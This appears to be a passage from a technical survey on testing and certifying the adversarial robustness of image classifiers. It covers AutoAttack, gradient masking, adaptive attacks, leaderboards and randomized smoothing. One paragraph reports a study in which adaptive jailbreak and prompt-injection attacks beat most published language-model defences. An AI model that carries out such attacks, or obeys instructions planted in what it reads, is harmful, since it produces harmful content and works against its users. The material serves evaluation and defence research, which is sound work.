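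The two formulas partly capture the same effect, because larger models usually have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of model size stayed at 12.5 points per tenfold increase, but the effect of data fell to 0.46. On that estimate, the whole range of data accounts for a difference of only 2 points. This probably understates the value of data, since the models also differ in architecture, training method and image quality. Pairs of models that differ mainly in data show larger effects. For one CLIP architecture, going from 400 million to 2.5 billion images collected the same way cut attack success from 27.1% to 24.3%, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase.

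Data curation may matter more than either figure suggests. DINOv2-G, a transformer trained without labels on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate of any model, at 10.3%. The best models trained on 155 times as many web images came close but did not match it.

Architecture also made a large difference, but which architecture did better depended on the attack. The table shows average attack success (lower is better) for four models whose training data came from the same 14 million images.

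| Model | Parameters | Colour changes | Circle masks | Polygon masks | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 4.6% | 31.8% | 21.2% | 13.9% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 3.2% | 9.5% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 307 million | 8.0% | 54.0% | 44.1% | 20.6% |
| BEiT-L-16 | 307 million | 3.3% | 35.5% | 32.9% | 15.3% |

SwinV2, a transformer that relates patches mostly within local windows, was far more robust to masks than ConvNeXt, but new backgrounds caused it to make errors nearly twice as often. BEiT-L and ViT-L are similar transformers of the same size, but BEiT-L was first trained to predict hidden patches, and it did better than ViT-L in every column. Parameter count alone would have been a poor way to rank these four models.

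If the attack is known, training against it can help more than scale. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-50 for three epochs, with polygon masks on half of the training images. On a ten-class test with the hardest mask at about half opacity, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.17%. A copy trained on a different, fainter mask scored 87.16%, about the same as a DINOv2 model with more than three times as many parameters. Six people averaged 93.33%, though each saw only 25 images at that level. The fine-tuned networks also handled new polygon shapes, densities and rotations.

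The networks did not cope nearly as well with new colours. A network trained on one colour scheme was clearly weaker on others, and training on two schemes with random shapes gave the most consistent results. The training modestly reduced clean ImageNet accuracy, from 80% to between 75% and 77%. These results suggest using part of the data budget to vary the features an attacker is likely to change, not just to add more examples of the same mask.

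### A worked allocation

Suppose a team wants a robust classifier for small images like those in CIFAR-10 and has 10²⁰ operations for the final training run. At the chip speed implied by the 3,000-year estimate, that is about 66 hours on one top-end GPU, and realistically two or three times as long. The team also has a generator with an FID of 1.65. Dividing 10²⁰ by 7,822 leaves 1.28 × 10¹⁶ for the product of parameters and images, and the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues then gives these predictions for accuracy under PGD:

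| Network | Parameters | Images | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-82-4 | 20 million | 640 million | 69.5% |
| WideResNet-28-12 | 53 million | 240 million | 70.0% |
| WideResNet-58-12 | 122 million | 105 million | 69.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 48 million | 69.3% |

Near the optimum, a thirteenfold range of model sizes changes the prediction by less than a point, so a team can choose a size based on the cost of running the finished model. The 53-million-parameter network is a good choice, at a fifth of the size of the largest. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a model half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute, provided it is trained on a little over twice as many images. I would be wary of going as low as 20 million parameters, because small networks trained on very large datasets did worse than the formula predicts, and the fit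 excluded most of those runs.

Image quality deserves more attention than the exact split. If FID worsens from 1.65 to 6.8, the predicted accuracy of the 53-million-parameter network falls from 70.0% to 63.8%. Ten times the compute, split optimally, would add only about 3 points. The team should therefore improve the generator first, and budget for it separately, because the formula does not include the compute needed to generate 240 million images. If that is too many, some repetition is acceptable, since the largest run in the study trained on 500 million images, of which only 300 million were different.

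The remaining choices take little of the budget to get right. The same study used batches of 2,048 for datasets of this size, with a learning rate of 0.2 up to 200 million images and 0.1 at 300 million, so a short pilot run should be enough to choose the rate for sizes in between. About one real image for every seven synthetic ones is a reasonable mix. A thousand real images should be held out of training and used to choose the checkpoint.

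Without a generator, data is the scarce resource. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on the 50,000 real images alone, it peaked after about 90 epochs. Even a WideResNet-70-16 would reach that point with less than a tenth of the 10²⁰-operation budget, and further training would make it worse. The rest of the budget is better used to obtain more images, which can be unlabelled if an ordinary classifier supplies the labels.

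## How to test whether measured robustness is real

A model can score well under attack because it is robust or because the attacks were weak. Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so testers have to make a serious attempt to lower it. They usually fix the threat model, run AutoAttack, check for gradient masking, write an attack for the particular defence, and report the lowest accuracy found.

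### Fixing the threat model

The tester should settle the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge before running any attack, so that the results cannot influence the choice. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the budgets for their public leaderboard at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They also assumed that the attacker knows everything about the model.

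Small departures from the standard budget of 8/255 affect measured robustness. A few leaderboard entries used 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) measured a small adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack as 54.11% at 7/255 and 49.12% at 8/255. At that rate, using 0.031 raises measured accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The number of test images also limits precision. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the AutoAttack benchmark on 1,024 images per model. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the sampling margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,024 images and 1 point with 10,000.

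### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because ordinary PGD often fails for avoidable reasons. The tester has to guess its fixed step size, and its cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), can stop providing a gradient. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing them badly.

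The ensemble begins with Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals, first after 22 of its 100 steps. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. This identifies models that seemed robust to PGD only because the step size was wrong.

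Next, Auto-PGD runs on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits to probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and its two closest rivals have 7 and 5. The correct class gets a probability of about 95%, and the cross-entropy gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the nearest rival's probability falls to about 10^−130, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

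$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}},$$

where z_correct is the correct class's logit, z_rival is the highest logit of any wrong class, and z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example it equals −3/5, or −0.6, before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the network's answer is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

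The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It uses gradients of the logits and can work on some models whose loss gradients are useless. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose a model that only seems robust because its gradients are hidden. It makes random changes, uses the model's output scores to decide which to keep, and stops after 5,000 queries.

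Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to change the classification of. Croce and colleagues demonstrated this on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which a network classified correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss made the network misclassify 19 of the 46, and a version with untargeted DLR loss added one more. The network still classified 26 of the 50 images correctly, or 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

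Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published networks that had no random components. The table shows accuracy under each attack for five CIFAR-10 networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 or 0.031. The last three networks come from defences by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
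|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

The three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same robustness estimates on the two adversarially trained networks, but at least one attack fails badly on each of the others. The Atzmon network had oversized logits of the kind described above, and dividing them by a constant made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective. FAB found no adversarial examples for the images that the Xiao network classified correctly, while Square Attack found them for most of those images. A tester who ran only one attack could have overstated the Pang network's robustness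 by 89 points.

AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation using 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not regard it as the strongest possible attack.

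### How gradient masking arises

Gradient masking occurs when misleading gradients hide harmful perturbations. Oversized logits are one cause, and single-step adversarial training can be another. Some defences are designed in a way that makes masking unavoidable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three such designs in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found a way around each.

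The simplest case is a defence with a non-differentiable step, such as rounding every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the image. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, even though a slightly larger change would move a pixel to the next level. Athalye and colleagues' solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, including the rounding, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many iterations. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well works far less well, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

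Randomness is another cause. If a defence randomly resizes or shifts each image, the gradient from one run may point in a direction that does not help on the next. The attacker can average the gradient of the loss over several draws r₁, …, r_n of the randomness:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y; r_k).$$

Averaging the gradient over many random draws of a randomised defence is called expectation over transformation. With 20 draws, the random part of the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 4.5. Croce and Hein used 20 draws per step when they ran AutoAttack on randomised defences. In all nine evaluations, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them. One defence's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

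The remaining design passes the input through a long loop, such as one that repeatedly adjusts an image to remove suspected perturbations. A gradient computed back through many repetitions can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. An attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

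- **A single-step attack beats an iterated one.** The iterated attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker could always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack, so the white-box attack needs improving.
- **Success does not reach 100% as ε grows.** At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, and with no limit at all, accuracy should be zero.
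- **Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.** A search through 100,000 random perturbations should not outperform a search with useful directions.
- **A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed at a small budget is still available at a larger one.

The Xiao and Pang networks both show the second sign, with wide margins over some white-box attacks. A small margin is less alarming. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including Mądry and colleagues' network, where it led by only 2 points.

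These signs can reveal masking, but their absence does not rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof of real robustness. The list does not cover every form of masking, as Athalye and colleagues said when they published it.

### Writing an adaptive attack

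An adaptive attack exploits what the tester knows about the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe designing one as a cycle. The tester reads the paper and the code, forms a hypothesis about why existing attacks fail, and designs a loss that gradient ascent can increase. If the new attack fails, the tester revises the hypothesis based on what went wrong.

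The loss that an attack maximises must also be higher for perturbations that succeed than for those that fail. For example, if a defence combines a classifier with a detector, an attack has to fool both. Suppose each part is scored so that a positive number means the attack has fooled it, and the loss is the sum of the two scores. A perturbation that scores 5 on the classifier and −1 on the detector fails, but its total of 4 is higher than the total of 2 for a perturbation that succeeds with 1 on each. Even a perfect optimiser would return the failure. Maximising the smaller of the two scores corrects this, because the smaller score is −1 for the failure and 1 for the success. Tramèr and colleagues found losses with this kind of inconsistency in many evaluations.

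Their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. They attacked the whole defence where they could, including its preprocessing steps, and added complexity only when plain gradient steps failed. Against complicated defences, defeating one or two components was often enough. Against detectors, they often chose an ordinary picture from another class and perturbed the input until its internal features matched that picture's. When a loss was hard to differentiate, a black-box attack sometimes optimised it better.

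Combining another defence with adversarial training can make a model less robust than adversarial training alone. This happened with several combinations because the added defence weakened the attack that generated the training examples.

No single strategy would have broken every defence in their study, so they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Later work on automated attack development tests this conclusion.

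### A record that did not hold

MeanSparse, the method of Amini and colleagues, shows how much an adaptive attack can change the conclusion. It modifies a network that has already had adversarial training. For each internal channel, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the channel's values over the training set. It then inserts this operation before the activation functions:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

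The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information for the classifier, but an attacker can exploit them. If a channel's values followed a bell curve, the operation would flatten about 16% of them with α = 0.2. It also sets the gradient to zero wherever it flattens a value.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients and checked whether the gain was real. On a small CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.2, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30%, which suggested that the benefit did not depend on masking gradients. Accuracy was lower under Auto-PGD than under Square Attack, as it should be, and fell steadily to 13.41% as the perturbation budget grew to 16/255. Their own adaptive attack, which penalised perturbations that changed the flattened values, lowered accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the unmodified network's 51.56%.

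RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack. The network it modifies, a WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and colleagues, scores 42.67%, so MeanSparse appeared to add 2.1 points. An attack using Auto-PGD with BPDA then reduced MeanSparse's score to 42.25%. Further testing of the original network lowered its score only to 42.66%.

The earlier adaptive attack had steered around the flattened values, whereas BPDA supplies a usable gradient through them. The same reversal occurred on the other leaderboards, as the best-known figures from Croce and colleagues show:

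| Test | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

This removes the evidence that MeanSparse makes networks more robust, but it does not prove that MeanSparse makes them less robust. On CIFAR-100, the final difference is 41 of 10,000 images, and both figures are upper bounds that a better attack could lower by different amounts.

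The case also shows why a tester should report the lowest accuracy found and name the attack that produced it. The best figure comes from combining all the attacks, so that an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every one. The Xiao network's accuracy was 20.44% under Square Attack alone and 18.50% under the four attacks combined, because some images that survived Square Attack were misclassified under another attack.

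### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and cascade adversarial training kept 15% at 0.015.

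Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to the level of a model without the defence. The teams behind 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. Many of the original adaptive tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one.

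Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. Results were better in Croce and Hein's larger survey, where 36 of 49 networks lost no more than 10 points. The most robust networks in that survey used variations of adversarial training. It is reasonable to start by assuming that a new variant of adversarial training has a somewhat inflated score, and that a new mechanism with a large reported gain may have no robustness at all.

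The same problem has recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce harmful content, and prompt injections, which plant malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues attribute the low reported rates to evaluations that reused fixed lists of old attacks or ran generic ones with little computing power. They gave their own attackers ample resources, so the results show that the defences can fail but not what resources an attack would need in practice.

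Adversarial training has withstood this kind of testing better than other defences, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not transfer across threat models.

### Progress on the leaderboard since 2018

The top CIFAR-10 entry in the RobustBench tables of Croce and colleagues is a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, published at a conference in 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The claim that MeanSparse had beaten it did not hold up. The top ImageNet entry is a Swin-L transformer trained with a method called MIMIR, from December 2023, with 59.68%. No entry in these tables is dated after 2024. As of August 2025, the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms showed that RobustBench's code had last changed on 31 March 2025, so the tables may omit newer results.

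The table shows selected milestones. The 2018 figure comes from Croce and Hein.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
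| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | October 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | XCiT-L12 transformer | September 2022 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L transformer | February 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MIMIR | December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and late 2020, but by only 8 in the following four years. On ImageNet, it rose by 30 points between 2019 and early 2023, and hardly at all after that. The last two ImageNet entries differ by six images if RobustBench used 5,000 test images, as in its example command. Clean accuracy rose along with robustness on both datasets. Even so, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* calls the state of the art far from satisfactory, and points out that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories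 with big computing budgets.

### What a leaderboard cannot show

RobustBench accepts only models that its standard attacks can test reliably. It excludes models with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop, unless they come with a proof. If such a defence is missing from the leaderboard, that is not evidence about its robustness. Researchers may also design defences that happen to resist AutoAttack, so RobustBench invites adaptive evaluations and ranks entries by the best-known accuracy.

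Each ranking uses one norm and one budget. The most commonly reported ranking covers CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under ℓ∞, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions its suitability. A score at 8/255 does not measure how quickly accuracy falls at larger budgets. Without MeanSparse, the accuracy of the small network that Amini and colleagues used fell from 49.12% at 8/255 to 11.97% at 16/255. A tester can fill these gaps by plotting accuracy at several budgets and repeating the test under ℓ2. The score at 8/255 also counts some images on which the perturbation has destroyed the evidence for the label.

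A network that is robust within a norm budget can still handle ordinary image changes poorly. In one demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an undefended network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the common types of image corruption.

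Results on small images may not carry over to larger ones either. The RaWideResNet design, a modified WideResNet, ranks 4th on CIFAR-10 but 17th on ImageNet, where transformers and newer convolutional networks lead. The XCiT-L12 transformer ranks 43rd on CIFAR-10, more than 13 points behind RaWideResNet, but is only about a point behind it on ImageNet. The versions differ in size and training data, so architecture does not explain the whole change. But a team working with large photographs should give more weight to the ImageNet ranking and still run the full procedure on its own images.

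## When robustness can be proved

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the model's answer for a given input. It covers attacks that have not been invented yet, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for at least the stated radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius, and the model's accuracy under an attack limited to the same radius is an upper bound.

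A certificate guarantees that a model gives the same answer for every input within the certified radius, though that answer may be wrong. The guarantee is still useful when an attacker may already have altered a deployed model's inputs. If the certified radius around the altered input exceeds the largest change the attacker can make, the model would have given the original input the same answer.

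*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact from conservative certification. Exact methods always determine whether a harmful perturbation exists within a given radius, but as of 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods are faster, and researchers use them on larger networks, but they may fail to certify an input that is robust.

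### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times and returns the class that f chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each entry of η is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

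1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. (Reusing the first copies would bias the count, because the candidate won on them.)
3. Compute a lower bound p on the true probability that f chooses the candidate under noise. The bound comes from a standard confidence interval for proportions and is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
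4. If p is above 1/2, return the candidate with the certified ℓ2 radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution function. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound p is then about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and the radius is about 1.16. With 60,500 votes, p is about 0.6 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.25, so the radius is only 0.13. With 50,300 votes, p falls just below 0.5 and the method abstains, even though the candidate won a majority.

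The formula follows from how far a perturbation can shift the vote. Adding δ to the input moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds of noisy images overlap heavily, so most votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given p, the classifier that loses votes fastest is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its vote share after the perturbation is

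$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example with p = 0.99, this share falls to 91% for a perturbation of length 0.5, 63% for length 1.0, and 50% for length 1.16. Any other classifier keeps at least as many votes.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size or design. It also gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same shares would change its answer. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues constructed a case in which g never changes its answer but the certified radius is almost zero.

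### Choosing the noise level

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, which is 24 times the radius of 1.16. Ordinary networks aren't trained on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on them.

Doubling σ doubles the radius for a given p, but it hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. A small σ limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 votes agree, p is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A classifier with σ = 0.25 therefore can't certify any image at a radius of 1.0.

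Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the noise level σ can vary between inputs as long as it stays constant within the certified radius of each input. They use one smoothed model to choose σ for each image and another to classify it, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certified none. But at a radius of 0.5, the fixed σ certified more images, 49.46% against 45.27%. Variable noise is therefore mainly useful when one model has to cover a wide range of radii, since a team that knows its perturbation budget in advance can choose a fixed σ to suit it.

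### Cost and abstention

Each certificate in Cohen and colleagues' experiments took 100,100 model calls, which ran in 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a single consumer GPU. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Many later studies, including *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), use 10,000 samples for the estimate. This cuts the computation by 90% but lowers the maximum radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

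RRISE avoids most of the sampling by training a network to predict the vote shares, then calibrating its predictions once on held-out data. This kind of calibration normally guarantees how often the radii are right across similar inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input.

An answer without a certificate needs far fewer calls. The table shows how often Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained with σ = 0.25.

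| Model calls per image | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 69% |

With 100 calls, each answer took 0.15 seconds. Most of the extra abstentions were on images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway, so accuracy fell by only 4 points.

An attacker can make a smoothed model abstain much more often. A perturbation just shorter than the certified radius can bring the leading class's share of the vote close to 50%, so that a small sample no longer identifies that class reliably. The certificate still holds, because the most likely class has not changed, but the user gets no answer. Anyone deploying a smoothed model needs a plan for these cases, such as passing them to a person.

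### Smoothing with diffusion denoisers

Training f on noisy images lowers its accuracy. An alternative is to remove the noise before classifying. Early versions used purpose-built denoisers and certified only 33% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser, followed by an ordinary pretrained classifier. Without training anything, they certified 71.1% at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. The best earlier method of any kind had certified 57%, and Cohen and colleagues had certified 49%.

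The only adjustment was to match the two kinds of noise. At step t, a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α_t plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − α_t, where α_t falls as t rises. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose the step at which

$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t} = \sigma^2,$$

multiplied the noisy image by √α_t, and ran the denoiser once. Generating a picture normally takes many denoising steps, but each one adds fresh noise, and the model may fill in details from a different class. A single step gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original, and it keeps 10,000 or more samples per image affordable.

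With the classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, the method reached a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. That classifier had also been trained on a larger dataset, but one trained only on CIFAR-10 still reached 76.7% and 63.8%. The advantage over earlier methods disappeared at large radii, where even a single denoising step can produce the wrong object. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

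Later work has mostly tried to fix this weakness or reduce the computation needed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, added a second, local smoothing step after denoising and raised the best ImageNet result at a radius of 1.5 from 36% to 53%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a gradient step on the noise to help find the images that the denoiser distorts most harmfully, then fine-tunes the classifier on them. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. It beat the method of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet by 5.3% on average with about 85 times less computation. An earlier method with many denoising steps took up to 52 minutes to certify one image.

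### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Another approach is to design the network so that its output can't change quickly. If K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, a perturbation of length ε changes the output by at most Kε. For a two-class network whose answer is the sign of a score s(x), the certified radius is |s(x)|/K. With more classes, each rival class gives its own radius, and the certified radius is the smallest of these. For example, if the map from the image to all the class scores has K = 1, the gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation. A gap of 0.4 then gives a radius of 0.28.

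A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this product is often far larger than the true constant. Twenty layers that each stretch a change by at most 1.5 times have a product of about 3,300, although hardly any change would be stretched that much by every layer. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of exactly 1, such as multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, that computing the certificate then takes a single forward pass. Unlike a smoothing certificate, it also has no sampling error.

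These restrictions have made it hard to build large, accurate networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, addressed this partly by replacing convolutions. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore uses plain shifts to mix information between positions and orthogonal matrices for the rest of the mixing. An update rule keeps the matrices orthogonal throughout training with little computation, which allowed the researchers to train networks of up to 2 billion parameters.

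### Propagating bounds through the layers

Bound propagation starts with the range of every input value under an ℓ∞ budget and calculates the range of every value in each later layer. For a layer that computes Wz + b, suppose each input lies within r of a centre μ. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for interval bound propagation, the simplest version:

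$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A neuron with weights 2 and −1, and inputs of 0.5 ± 0.1 and 0.3 ± 0.1, has a value of 0.7 ± 0.3. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, is applied to both ends of the range. At the output, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out, the method needs a lower bound on the gap between the correct class's score and each other score. If all the lower bounds are positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

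The ranges are valid but can be much too wide, because the method does not track which values vary together. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width accumulates over many layers, so certified training methods train the network so that its bounds stay narrow.

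That training is costly. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists CIFAR-10 results for several networks of this type, including these:

| Training method | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
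| Interval bounds | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |

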